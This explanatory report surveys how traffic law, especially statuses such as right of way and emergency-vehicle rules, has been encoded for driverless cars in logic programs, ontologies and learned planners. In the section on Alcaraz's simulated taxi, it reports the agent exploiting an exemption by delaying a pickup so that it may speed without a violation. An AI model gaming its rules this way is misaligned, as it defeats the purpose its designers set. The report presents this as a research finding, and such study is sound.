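A programmer could keep the single status and write an exception for each combination that does not apply. With six routes, eight consequences and e exceptions, this takes 14 + e rules, while direct rules from routes to consequences take 48 − e. Both methods take 31 rules when e = 17, and with more exceptions, direct rules take fewer. To apply the exceptions, the program must also record how each vehicle got its status, a detail the status was supposed to hide.

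Splitting the status may work better. Suppose all six routes carry five of the consequences, but only three routes carry the other three. Linking each route directly to its consequences would take 39 rules. With one status for the five shared consequences and another for the remaining three, the program would need only 17, nine to assign the statuses and eight for the consequences. Californian law has a similar split between "exempt" and "signalling for passage", although there the two statuses are separate because they have different conditions. If no two routes had any consequences in common, a shared status would save no rules.

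Brożek thinks Ross was wrong about the meaning of such words and underestimated their usefulness. Ross's argument that "tû-tû" refers to nothing would also apply to "totem animal" or even "food" once a rule mentioned them. A status also connects otherwise unrelated rules, which may make them easier to learn and apply, and it helps people decide new cases. For example, if a city started sending paramedics out on electric bikes, lawmakers could ask whether the bikes should count as emergency vehicles instead of writing every duty again for them. But if they answered yes, all eight consequences would follow, including any that made no sense for a bike.

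### The rules in code

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, keeps constitutive rules, obligations and permissions in three separate lists. In one of his examples, signing a contract makes someone an employee, and employees may enter the office. Wolfram Language suits this because it works by replacing one expression with another, so a rule is just an arrow. The same structure for an ambulance, with labels that each stand for several facts, would be:

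```
constitutiveRules = {
  "signallingAmbulanceNearby" -> "vehicleWithRightOfWay",
  "signallingAmbulanceOnCall" -> "exemptVehicle"};
obligationRules = {"vehicleWithRightOfWay" -> "carMustPullOver"};
permissionRules = {"exemptVehicle" -> "mayPassRedLight"};

"signallingAmbulanceNearby" /. constitutiveRules /. obligationRules
```

The symbol `/.` applies a list of rules. The last line turns the nearby ambulance into a vehicle with right of way, and then into "carMustPullOver". Replacing `obligationRules` with `permissionRules` and starting from "signallingAmbulanceOnCall" would give "mayPassRedLight".

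Wiles acknowledges that his implementation has no priorities or defeasible rules. If "officerWavesCarOn" were added to the input, the code would include it in the output but still return "carMustPullOver". The simple version can therefore derive the duty to pull over for an ambulance, but it can't let an officer's signal override that duty. To add this, a programmer would need something like Governatori and Rotolo's logic.

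Larger collections of legal rules also depend heavily on statuses. Wiles cites DAPRECO, a knowledge base of European data protection law with 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. Almost two-thirds of its rules are constitutive, meaning they determine what counts as what.

Wiles also tested whether a language model could write such rules from English. In January 2024, GPT-4 translated four sentences, and three of the results ran without errors but encoded the wrong rule. One sentence ordered people to leave the room if they were blond or not wearing a tie. GPT-4's code ordered everyone out. Three of its four test cases were people who should have left anyway, and Wiles did not notice the mistake at the time. For "every man is obliged to run", the code worked, but it labelled everyone it was given as a man instead of leaving a constitutive rule to determine who counts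 as one. The traffic equivalent would be a function that makes cars pull over for any vehicle an engineer gives it as input.

Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was, but the code they write still needs tests for cases where the duty should not arise. For the ambulance, these would include a siren without a lamp, a lamp without a siren, a private van with both, and an officer waving the car on.

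## Which traffic rules have researchers already encoded, and do the encodings contain statuses?

Researchers have encoded much of the UK Highway Code, overtaking rules from Queensland, Australia, and selected German rules for motorways, junctions and pedestrian crossings. Most encodings derive duties directly from physical facts. A few contain a status, such as priority at a junction, but none covers emergency vehicles in full.

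An encoding can state the step from fact to status as an explicit rule, as in Searle's formula. It can also include the step in the definition of a term such as "has priority", or leave it to the programmer, who decides what the program will receive as a fact. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) distinguishes codification, which turns a legal sentence into a formula, from concretisation, which gives each term in the formula an exact meaning. A lawyer who checks only the formula will miss any status that an engineer defined during concretisation.

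### The Highway Code as advice to the car

The largest of these encodings is the Rules of the Road Advisor, a program that Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) present in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and left out those that do not concern driverless cars, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility. They wrote the rest in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program has 313 rules, because some Highway Code rules needed more than one Prolog rule.

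A car that consults the Advisor sends it a context, a set of beliefs and a set of intentions. The context is either "standard" or "emergency", the beliefs describe the car and the road, and the intentions describe what the car is about to do. A rule applies if its context matches the car's and the car has sent every belief and intention that the rule lists. The Advisor then returns the rule's actions, each labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if it is only advice. For example, this rule makes a car turn off its fog lights once visibility is clear:

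```
rule(r226b, standard, [visibilityClear], [], [must-fog_lights_off]).
```

The empty brackets mean that the rule applies whatever the car intends to do.

Some of the beliefs that a car sends to the Advisor involve a status, although fog lights do not. In a test query about a red light, the car sent 15 beliefs. One was that the light was red, which is a brute fact. Another was that all the children on board were using child seats "as required", which is a legal conclusion, because something must first have worked out which children need one. The Advisor takes both as given. This lets Collenette and colleagues keep the rules separate from each manufacturer's software, but the car has to derive the statuses from the facts, so two cars could describe the same junction differently and get different advice.

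A rule applies whenever the car has sent the beliefs that the rule lists, so sending extra beliefs can never switch it off. A car that reported both a red light and an officer waving it through would still have a duty to stop. Collenette and colleagues noticed an implicit ranking in the Highway Code, in which people directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. They did not encode this ranking, leaving the car to resolve conflicts. Changing the context to "emergency" does switch off the standard rules, but only all at once.

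They tested the Advisor in a simple simulated world with three situations: a traffic light, a slow vehicle to overtake and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One simulated car followed all the advice and drove well. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the advice labelled "must". It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking and made its right turn in front of oncoming traffic. A car that followed only the legally binding part of this encoding would therefore give way poorly. The red-light query took about a millisecond on a 2020 desktop computer, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

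### Priority as a number

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Metric temporal logic also has durations, so it can express a duty to stand still for three seconds before crossing a stop line. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) uses metric temporal logic to encode five German junction rules, based on the road traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers.

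Their encoding has a term for right of way, "has priority", which compares two cars. Each approach to a junction gets a number for each direction a car might take, and the car with the higher number has priority. The table gives the numbers for four common cases.

| Sign on the approach | Turning left | Going straight | Turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No sign | 3 | 3 | 3 |
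| Give way | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A car going straight along a priority road has the number 5 and a car at a give-way sign has the number 2, so the car with the 5 has priority. If the numbers are equal and there are no working traffic lights, the car on the right has priority, which is the German default.

A car must then stay out of the junction unless it can cross without endangering a car that has priority over it. The encoding defines "endangering" with numbers the engineers chose. For example, a car endangers another if the other car is less than 15 metres behind and has to brake at 1 m/s² or harder. It also endangers the other car if it is in the area where their paths cross less than a second before the other car gets there.

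"Has priority" represents a status, because it relates two road users at a particular place and changes what one of them may do. Each number in the table is in effect a counts-as rule. For instance, a car going straight from an approach with a priority sign counts as having priority level 5. But the numbers do not show the legal reasons behind them. The table gives a car at a give-way sign priority over a car at a stop sign, although no formula states this rule. A lawyer who doubted it would have to trace it back to the numbers 2 and 1 in the table.

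The numbers also belong to the approach rather than the vehicle, so an ambulance at a give-way sign would have a 2 like any other vehicle, even with its siren on. An engineer could fix this by redefining "has priority", which would change every rule that uses the term. Maierhofer and colleagues also leave out police officers' signals, pedestrians and cyclists.

When four cars arrive together at a junction without signs, each has another car on its right, as in the standoff at a four-way stop. Under this encoding, a car may enter if it does not endanger the car on its right, so the first to go complies as long as the others stay put. The cars still need a way to determine which goes first.

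Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. At two real German junctions, almost all drivers gave way correctly, and about 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule. Most of the others rolled slowly over the line or stopped slightly beyond it. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping a little too late. These figures measure how often vehicles satisfied the formulas, not whether a court would agree with the formulas. For example, a driver who stopped at a stop sign for two seconds would break the rule because the engineers had chosen a minimum of three.

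The same research group had encoded motorway rules two years earlier, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020). They checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles against these rules. About 63% kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits and 37% obeyed every rule tested. A driverless car that expected other drivers to follow the rules would therefore often be wrong.

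*Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (2024) uses temporal logic to check whether cars can obey the rules at a junction before they set off across it. Engineers write the junction's requirements as a formula. A program then works backwards from the goal to find the positions and times from which the vehicles can still meet those requirements, and uses these to check that all of them can cross safely. If the law changes, the engineers can edit the formula. The method does not need a term for right of way, though a formula could include one.

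### From signs to a pedestrian crossing

Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) make the step to a status explicit in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. An ontology, in this sense, is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in some domain and the relations between them. They encoded section 26 of the German road traffic regulations, which requires drivers to let pedestrians use a pedestrian crossing if they evidently want to. Four of their rules, put into English, are:

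1. If the crossing's painted lines are in the zone ahead, the car has detected the lines.
2. If the car has detected the lines and the blue crossing sign, and is near the crossing, there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
3. If there is a valid pedestrian crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car should stay in its lane and stop.

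Rule 2 is a counts-as rule, but it mixes the conditions for the status with the car's evidence for it. Under the administrative guideline that Salem and colleagues used, the lines are compulsory and the blue sign indicates the crossing. The crossing is valid whether or not a car is nearby or has detected the lines and sign. German pedestrian crossings also have to be in a built-up area, but the researchers list this part of the context as an assumption instead of a condition in the rule. On a country road, a car applying the rule could infer a crossing that has no legal status.

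Two rules would be clearer, one under which the lines count as a pedestrian crossing in a built-up area and another that treats a detection as evidence of the lines. Rule 3 is a guess about what a person wants, so it assigns no status. None of the four rules gives the pedestrian right of way, so the program derives the car's manoeuvre directly from the pedestrian's intention.

The guess in rule 3 caused a failure. In the first of two test scenarios, a pedestrian stepped towards the crossing and the program correctly concluded that the car should stop. In the second, the pedestrian crossed between the car and the crossing. Rule 3 did not apply, so the program concluded that the car should continue at its desired speed, which would have led to a collision. The researchers repaired the rule by removing the requirement that the pedestrian be near the crossing, citing German court decisions that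 in some cases let pedestrians cross outside the lines. But the car would now stop for everyone standing on the pavement close to a crossing.

Because the chain was explicit, the researchers could see that the inference about the pedestrian's intention had failed and that the crossing's status was correct. They argue that direct translations into temporal logic, including those by Maierhofer's group, hide such assumptions. Their evidence is limited to two scenarios, which they entered by hand. They intend the ontology for developers specifying a car's behaviour and have not run it in a moving car.

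Ontologies can also represent statuses more generally. Trypuz, Kulicki and Sopek's *Ontology of autonomous driving based on the SAE J3016 standard* encodes the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, and distinguishes roles from dispositions. A car loses its disposition to steer itself only if something physical changes, such as a component breaking. A person can gain or lose the role of driver when their circumstances change, without changing physically, and a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. "Emergency vehicle" would fit naturally among the roles, although this ontology covers driving automation, not traffic law.

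### Exceptions to overtaking rules in Queensland

The logic of Governatori and Rotolo lets a stronger rule defeat a weaker one. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, a version of it with obligations and permissions. *Traffic rule formalization for autonomous vehicle* describes the method, which classifies a rule's effects as obligations, prohibitions or permissions. The method is meant to deal with exceptions and with vague expressions that a computer cannot apply directly.

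For example, a programmer could rank a general prohibition below a permission to overtake on the left when the vehicle ahead is waiting to turn right. In the Advisor, the programmer would have to rewrite the prohibition for each new exception.

These rules produce deontic powers, such as a permission to overtake, not statuses. According to Collenette and colleagues, the Queensland program gets its information about the surroundings from an ontology. Any step from a physical fact to a status would therefore be made in the ontology's terms, before the overtaking rule applies. This may matter little for overtaking, which depends mostly on speeds, distances and lane markings, but it would matter more for emergency vehicles.

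In the first tests, experts interpreted the results of simulated overtaking manoeuvres. The researchers later ran 40 experiments on eight realistic traffic scenarios to check whether cars had complied with the rules. They have also extended the method so that it can choose a manoeuvre as well as judge one afterwards.

### Putting the priority back into rule 170

Rule 170 of the Highway Code concerns pedestrians crossing a road that a driver is turning into or out of. It contains a counts-as rule in plain English: "If they have started to cross they have priority, so give way". X is a pedestrian who has started to cross, Y is having priority, and C is the turn at the junction. The words "so give way" add the driver's duty.

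At least two published encodings of rule 170 drop the priority. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) covers the Highway Code's 14 junction rules and writes this one as:

```
□ (watch(AV,JC,RU) ∧ cross(RU,JC) → give-way(AV,JC))
```

The square means "always", AV is the autonomous vehicle, JC is the junction and RU is another road user. The formula presumably means that the car gives way if it is watching a road user who is crossing at the junction.

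The other is in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert into Prolog. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) uses it to encode the same 14 rules, so that people and cars could work from one text. A later paper, *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, December 2025), gives a version of rule 170 in which a vehicle at a junction should give way to any pedestrian who is crossing or waiting to cross. This version leaves out the condition that the vehicle is turning, as well as the priority, so taken literally it also applies to a car going straight on while a pedestrian crosses the side road.

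Restoring the status to the temporal-logic version takes two formulas, which are an illustration and have not been tested:

```
□ (turn(AV,JC) ∧ cross(RU,JC) → priority(RU,AV,JC))
□ (priority(RU,AV,JC) → give-way(AV,JC,RU))
```

The first is the counts-as rule and the second is the regulative rule.

The main advantage of the new formulas is that the pedestrian has priority whether or not the car notices them. Under the published formula, a car that fails to notice a pedestrian has no duty to give way, so a program checking the car's records after a collision would find no breach of this rule. With the new formulas, it would find that the car broke its duty. Watching for pedestrians can then be a separate duty, and an investigator can tell whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and failed to give way.

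Defining "priority" as a status adds a formula and a term, which is worthwhile only if other rules use the status, such as one for pedestrians on marked crossings. A mistake in the definition would also spread to every rule that uses it. The arrow still means a plain "if", so exceptions would need extra conditions or a defeasible logic.

The rewriting also shows that a duty to give way can exist without priority. Under Rule 170, drivers should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross, but only pedestrians who have started to cross have priority. A complete version therefore needs a third formula that links a waiting pedestrian directly to the advice to give way. The single condition in Logical English treats both groups of pedestrians alike, which is simpler but loses a distinction that might affect who was at fault.

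Priority between cars can also be lost when a rule is encoded. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) explains one junction rule in English as giving the right of way to the car going straight, but the corresponding formula describes only the entrances the cars use, the directions they take and which car eventually enters the junction. A program that used the formula could not report who had the right of way.

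### How much of the law on emergency vehicles is there?

A full encoding would need rules for what makes a vehicle an emergency vehicle, when its driver is exempt from other rules, and when everyone else must make way. The table lists the closest match to each in these encodings.

| Part of the law | Closest encoding | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a vehicle an emergency vehicle | Sartor and Wyner give each vehicle a type and a status | Rules that work out the status from the facts |
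| When its driver is exempt | Sartor and colleagues let ambulances pass red lights | The purpose of the journey |
| When others must make way | Maierhofer and colleagues encode the emergency lane on motorways | An approaching emergency vehicle |

The Advisor covers the whole Highway Code, so it may also contain advice on letting emergency vehicles pass. But the hard part is identifying a vehicle as an emergency vehicle, and the car would have to do that and supply the result as input.

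Sartor and colleagues simulated cars and ambulances driving on three roads with two junctions, one with traffic lights and the other with stop signs. Simulated cameras record a "potential violation" whenever a vehicle drives through a red light, and a program called the validator checks whether the vehicle had permission. A car's violation is punishable, but an ambulance's is "mitigated" and carries no penalty. An ambulance may pass the light only if no other vehicle is close enough to cause an accident. The researchers give examples of both outcomes but no success rates.

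The ambulance's permission comes from its type, which the program assigns when it creates the vehicle, so the programmer has already decided the vehicle's status. An ambulance going to a garage for repairs could pass a red light in the simulation, although not under British law. A British ambulance that qualifies and crosses carefully has not violated the signal at all. The simulation gives it the right penalty but treats the crossing as a violation, so a company's records would show violations that never happened.

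Sartor and Wyner go further by giving each vehicle both a type, such as "emergency vehicle", and a status, such as "normal" or "emergency". The status is needed to distinguish an ambulance on a call from one going to the garage. However, their published exception to the stop-sign rule tests only the type. An engineer could make the exception depend on the status instead, and add a counts-as rule that sets the status to "emergency" when the crew is on a qualifying call. Lawyers would still have to confirm that the law contains an exemption from stop signs.

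A second exception in the same rule applies to any vehicle that has a "justification", the framework's term for the goal behind its driving. Examples include taking a patient to hospital and being short of time. Read literally, the rule would let a car that is running late ignore a stop sign. The validator, which reviews the facts afterwards and decides whether to impose a penalty, would therefore need a stricter test than the printed one. Sartor and Wyner describe this part as a proof of concept and plan to collect measurements in later simulations.

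The framework also gives vehicles points and deducts them for violations. In the printed code, a vehicle's willingness to break rules is proportional to the points it has left, so a vehicle that starts with 12 points and loses three becomes a quarter less willing to break the next rule. Like Guala and Hindriks's delta, this reduces a duty to a penalty for breaking it, and a vehicle with enough points can take the penalty and break the rule.

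In the framework, letting an emergency vehicle pass is a mitigating circumstance for other drivers. A car that crosses a red light to make room for an ambulance might escape a penalty. But the printed rules impose no duty to make room, so a car that obeys the red light and stays in the ambulance's way breaks none of them. To treat that car as having broken a duty, the framework needs a rule that gives the ambulance right of way.

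Germany's emergency-lane rule for motorways is easier to encode, because drivers in slow traffic must leave a lane free even when no emergency vehicle is coming. Maierhofer and colleagues define congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane moving at no more than 10 km/h, and slow-moving traffic as the same with a limit of 30 km/h. In either case, if the road is at least seven metres wide, cars in the leftmost lane must keep to its left edge and all others must keep as far right as they can. Congestion is a status here because it changes what drivers must do, and the encoding defines it inside a term.

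All the recorded vehicles complied with this rule, but only because none of the recordings contained a traffic jam. The rule therefore raised no false alarms, but the recordings did not test whether it would catch a driver who blocked the lane. A driverless car could follow the rule without recognising an ambulance, since it needs only the speeds and positions of the vehicles around it and the width of the road.

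## Where in the driving software would such rules sit, and does a car trained on data need them?

Engineers could use counts-as rules to limit what the planner may choose, check the paths it proposes, penalise violations during training, or test recorded and simulated drives. A car trained on data can learn to obey traffic signs without using written rules as it drives. But in the best evidence so far, written rules shaped the training examples, and the car still needed information about which sign it was facing.

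### Four places for the rules

| Place | What the rules receive | What they return | Time available | If they give no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the planner | The scene before the planner chooses | The lawful manoeuvres | A fraction of a second | The planner has no limits, or nothing lawful to choose |
| Checker | A proposed path and the predicted scene | Accept or reject | A fraction of a second for all the paths | The car needs a fallback |
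| Reward during training | The situation after each action | A penalty or none | No deadline, but millions of repetitions | The car may learn that a violation is allowed |
| Test of finished drives | The whole recording | A list of violations | Hours if necessary | A person reviews the drive |

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) added limits, such as hard braking before a stop line, to existing planners in a simulator. They counted a drive as a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. The limits raised one planner's success rate from 2.9% to 80.0%. This is a best case, because the limits had direct access to the rule each scene tested.

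A car whose limits apply only to its next action may lawfully enter a narrow street and then have nowhere to pull over when an ambulance comes up behind. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, points out that if no lawful action is left, the planner has to choose an unlawful one, and it has never learned which would be least bad.

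A checker works after the planner, like the layer in Waymo's system that checks each proposed path. Speed matters more here because there may be many paths. Suppose the planner proposes 30 paths every tenth of a second, and the rules take 6 milliseconds to work out the statuses and 1 millisecond to apply the duties. Repeating both steps for every path would take 210 milliseconds, more than twice the time available. But the ambulance's status as an emergency vehicle doesn't depend on which path the car takes. The program can work out that status once and then check the duties for each path, which takes 36 milliseconds in total. It only has to rework statuses that depend on the path, such as whether the car has priority over another car whose path it would cross.

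The fallback for when the checker fails also needs care, because a car that stops in its lane could block an ambulance.

Rules used in training don't have to run in the car. However, gaps in them are more dangerous than gaps in rules that do, because an action the rules don't cover goes unpenalized, just like one they permit. An engineer could avoid this by discarding any training run in which the rules didn't cover an action.

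Tests of finished drives, such as Sartor and Wyner's validator, are the easiest to add because they work on any car, including one with a single end-to-end model. A company could use one set of rules in all four places, but a mistake would then go unnoticed, because the car would pass the test even when it followed a faulty rule. Having different people write the rules for the test would be safer.

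### Statuses between the facts and the duties

Wherever the rules sit, the program needs a way to connect counts-as rules to regulative ones. de Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019), in *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, describe one called Situated Artificial Institutions. They designed it for systems in which many independent programs, or "agents", interact. Applied to traffic, it would work as follows:

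1. The program records brute facts about agents, events and states. For example, a van is present, an officer waves, and the three vehicles ahead are moving at 8 km/h.
2. Counts-as rules give these things statuses. The van counts as an emergency vehicle, the wave as a command to proceed, and the slow vehicles as congestion.
3. These statuses can trigger further counts-as rules, as in Searle's stacks.
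4. Regulative rules refer only to statuses. "A driver in an emergency vehicle's path must make way" does not mention lamps, sirens or kerbs.
5. Every agent with the relevant status gets its own copy of the duty. The program then tracks whether each copy is active, fulfilled or violated, and whether the agent repaired a violation before a deadline.

Each counts-as rule has the form "x count-as y when t while m", where t is an event and m is a condition that must continue to hold. This form can therefore express both the event rules and the classification rules that Sileno and colleagues distinguish. A rule can also omit x when the status does not belong to any object.

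The researchers use a flood as their example. A person who checks in at a particular electronic table counts as the mayor, and people who check in at another count as firefighters. Placing an object at a certain point on a table counts as evacuating the town centre, and so does sending a certain message. When the centre becomes insecure, each of the three firefighters must evacuate it. Tom places the object and Jim sends the message, so both have done their duty. Ana does neither, so the program records a violation against her when the centre becomes secure again.

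Ana is at fault because the duty refers to an event that each firefighter has to produce. If it referred to a state, such as the centre being empty, anyone could have fulfilled it for all three. Traffic law needs both kinds of duty. Every driver in an ambulance's path has to pull over, even if others already have. But if drivers at a four-way stop had a duty to ensure that somebody has right of way, one driver could fulfil it for everyone with a wave.

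The program also records a violation against Ana because her duty was to act while the centre was insecure, and that condition ended before she had acted. An engineer who copied this pattern would record a violation against every car that was still braking when the ambulance turned onto another road. Attaching the duty to the status "in the ambulance's path" would be better, because in this model an agent that loses the status behind a duty also loses the duty, without a violation.

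De Brito and colleagues have published a working interpreter with examples, but their paper does not apply it to driving.

### What changes at a border

The duty refers only to statuses, so a car can sometimes keep the same duty when it enters another legal system. The table shows this with simplified rules for an approaching ambulance.

| Part of the program | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
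| What counts as signalling for passage | A red lamp to the front and a siren | A blue light and a horn |
| What counts as making way | Pulling over to the right-hand edge, clear of any intersection, and stopping | Clearing the way immediately |
| The duty | A driver in the path of a vehicle signalling for passage must make way | The same |

Only the counts-as rules in the first two rows change. But changing only those rules doesn't work at every border. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the first row, so an engineer would have to change the duty too.

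Road signs are easier to transfer between countries. Smirnova and colleagues took 34 signs from Russian traffic law and looked for a sign or marking with the same meaning in six other countries. They found a match for 84% of the 34 signs in France, 91% in Germany and China, 97% in the United Kingdom and 100% in Turkey. For the signs with a match, an engineer would need to change only what the sign looks like, which is the X in Searle's formula. The figures do not cover rules of priority that apply without a sign.

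### Telling the program what a status is for

In Situated Artificial Institutions, a status is a label, and the program doesn't record why anyone would want it. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (Cunha, Hübner and de Brito, 2021) proposes adding this information. In its example, several agents want a book, but their programmers have described the goal in different words. In a bookshop, transferring money counts as paying, and in a library, signing a loan form has a similar role. A separate list links the status "pay" to the purpose "have a book" and to the words each agent uses. If a new agent arrives, only that list has to change, whereas without purposes each institution would need extra counts-as rules to suit each agent's vocabulary.

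A car's planner might start with the goal "let the ambulance past", look up which status serves that goal ("making way"), and then look up what counts as making way in the country it is in. It could also use the goal to detect when a prescribed manoeuvre would not help, such as pulling over into the only gap the ambulance could have used. It would still need a further rule to determine what to do instead.

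Cunha and colleagues illustrate the proposed design with scenarios but have not implemented it. The system's developers choose the purposes, so a car would rely on an engineer's view of what the law is for.

### A taxi that learns from its violations

Alcaraz did implement a system with counts-as rules, called π-NoCCHIO, and used it to train a simulated driverless taxi. The taxi learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and receives numerical rewards. After each action, a component called the judge works out whether the taxi has broken a rule. In one worked example, the taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park:

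1. The judge turns the raw data into facts. The taxi is in service and has stopped on the road, and there is a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces.
2. Models of the taxi company and of law enforcement apply their own counts-as rules to these facts to produce arguments. The company's argument is that the vehicle is a taxi, and law enforcement's is that there is parking nearby.
3. The arguments can defeat rules or each other. Being a taxi is an exception to the ban on stopping on the road, but nearby parking defeats that exception.
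4. The ban therefore applies, and the judge returns −1 for the violation.

Some of these counts-as rules do not assign a status in Searle's sense. For example, one of the company's rules produces the argument "there is little traffic", which only describes the road. But the rules do separate the facts from the reasons for and against applying a ban, and they handle exceptions.

The taxi learns two estimates for every action: the reward it can expect and the number of violations. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest reward. In another of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting and there is a parking space nearby:

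| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. If the program subtracted a penalty from the reward instead, the penalty would have to exceed 40 for the taxi to drive on, and a more valuable fare could make stopping worthwhile again. Guala and Hindriks's delta has the same problem. Keeping the two estimates separate avoids it.

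Alcaraz tested the system on a ten-by-ten grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a building, and could move slowly or fast in four directions. It could not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, with exceptions for the last two. It could collect the passenger from the road or, for a small penalty, from a parking space. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop processor.

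| Version | What was different | What the taxi learned |
|---|---|---|
| A | The basic task | To avoid violations, with a reward of 77 out of a possible 79 |
| B | Waiting cost nothing before the pickup | To get the highest possible reward without a violation, by waiting until evening |
| C | An operator sometimes enforced the speeding ban despite an exception | To obey the operator |
| D | A short cut crossed one square of pavement | To take the short cut only if its settings tolerated one violation |

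Version B had the most worrying result. A taxi could be exempt from the speeding ban if it was running late with a passenger in the evening, so the taxi delayed its pickup until evening, making itself late so that it could speed without breaking a rule. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to reduce it. On real roads, a car that is allowed to enter a bus lane to make way for an ambulance might learn to linger near hospitals so that it can use the lane more often.

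The rules were also quick to evaluate. Working out which arguments stand took 6 milliseconds on average for a network of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks between them. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 8 centimetres in that time. Repeated at each of two million training steps, though, the same calculation would add more than three hours for each rule evaluated.

The experiments had no other traffic, so they did not test right of way or emergency vehicles. They do show that counts-as rules with exceptions can train a simple driver, which can then drive without the rules.

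### Learning to yield from examples

Human drivers pull over for ambulances without consulting the vehicle code, and a model trained on enough recordings of them might do the same, because sirens, flashing lamps and cars moving aside tend to occur together. It might also learn behavior that no statute describes, such as how drivers in a narrow street edge forward to open a gap. Nobody would have to maintain a rulebook, which *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes as slow to write and costly to keep up to date.

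One drawback of imitating human drivers is that they break traffic rules. Most drivers in the German motorway recordings from Maierhofer's group broke at least one, and a model that copied them perfectly would copy their violations too.

TrafficSignBench, by Smirnova and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on what planners learn. It has 5,800 test scenes on real road layouts, with an automatic checker for each sign. In many scenes, breaking the rule has an advantage, for instance because the prohibited route is the shortest. Planners without explicit access to the rules both obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. This problem was not visible in ordinary measures of driving, since CaRL, the planner with the lowest score on this combined measure, reached its destination more often than any other in the group.

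The researchers then gave one of these planners, PlanT-2, further training on about 29,000 examples of lawful driving. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, and it obeyed the sign in 96.6% of drives. In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination. A learned planner can therefore follow many rules without looking them up.

But written rules had largely shaped the training examples. These came from planners with explicit rule limits, and the researchers used the checkers to keep only successful drives. They also gave PlanT-2 the identity of each sign and a place in its memory for the sign in force. That memory is close to a record of a status, such as "this is a 30 km/h zone". When they removed the signs' identities in a sample of 580 scenes, the success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%.

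Pedestrian crossings were the exception. In the same sample, the planner obeyed the crossing sign every time, even when the sign's identity was withheld, because it could still use the road markings and the pedestrians. This supports the case for learning without statuses, at least where the reason to yield is physically in front of the car. An ambulance is a harder case because, although its lamps and siren are easy to notice, whether they create a duty depends on where the car is and what kind of vehicle is using them.

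Priority was also harder to learn than most other rules. The trained planner succeeded in 57.2% of priority scenes, compared with 96.2% for speed limits and 90.8% for obstacles. The benchmark leaves out emergency vehicles and any right of way not set by a sign.

In *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated seven encounters with emergency vehicles. In some, the emergency vehicle crossed a junction against a red light or a stop sign, and in another it drove between two queues of cars. They tested seven learned models that predict where vehicles will go next. On average, none did better than assuming that every vehicle would continue at its current velocity. This suggests that learning from ordinary traffic prepares a model poorly for traffic around an emergency vehicle. The models had no extra training on such encounters, so they might do better with it.

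### Giving a language model the rulebook

A language model could use the law as written, without anyone turning it into formulas. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, and *MILD* (2026) both describe designs that search a store of legal texts and pass the relevant ones to the model. In the design the review covers, the model separates legal requirements from safety advice and then assesses each possible action. *MILD* keeps its store in numbered versions and requires the model to cite the clauses it used. Validators then check the decision against those clauses.

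The difficulty is finding the clauses that apply to a given situation. Jian and colleagues divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which driving situations each one applied to. These situations correspond to the C in Searle's formula. Recall is the share of correct matches that the model found, and precision is the share of its matches that were correct.

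| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 96% | 19% |
| The model with plain text search | 93% | 40% |
| The model with a trained guide to each type of situation | 95% | 76% |

Without the guide, the model found nearly every correct match but also many wrong ones. For example, it often linked a provision to junctions or crosswalks when the provision only mentioned traffic lights. The guide, a hierarchy of 227 types of road, object, weather and so on, removed most of these errors. Jian and colleagues have also used their method to add legal requirements to maps of nine robotaxi regions in the United States and China, and to monitor a car's compliance in real time during field tests.

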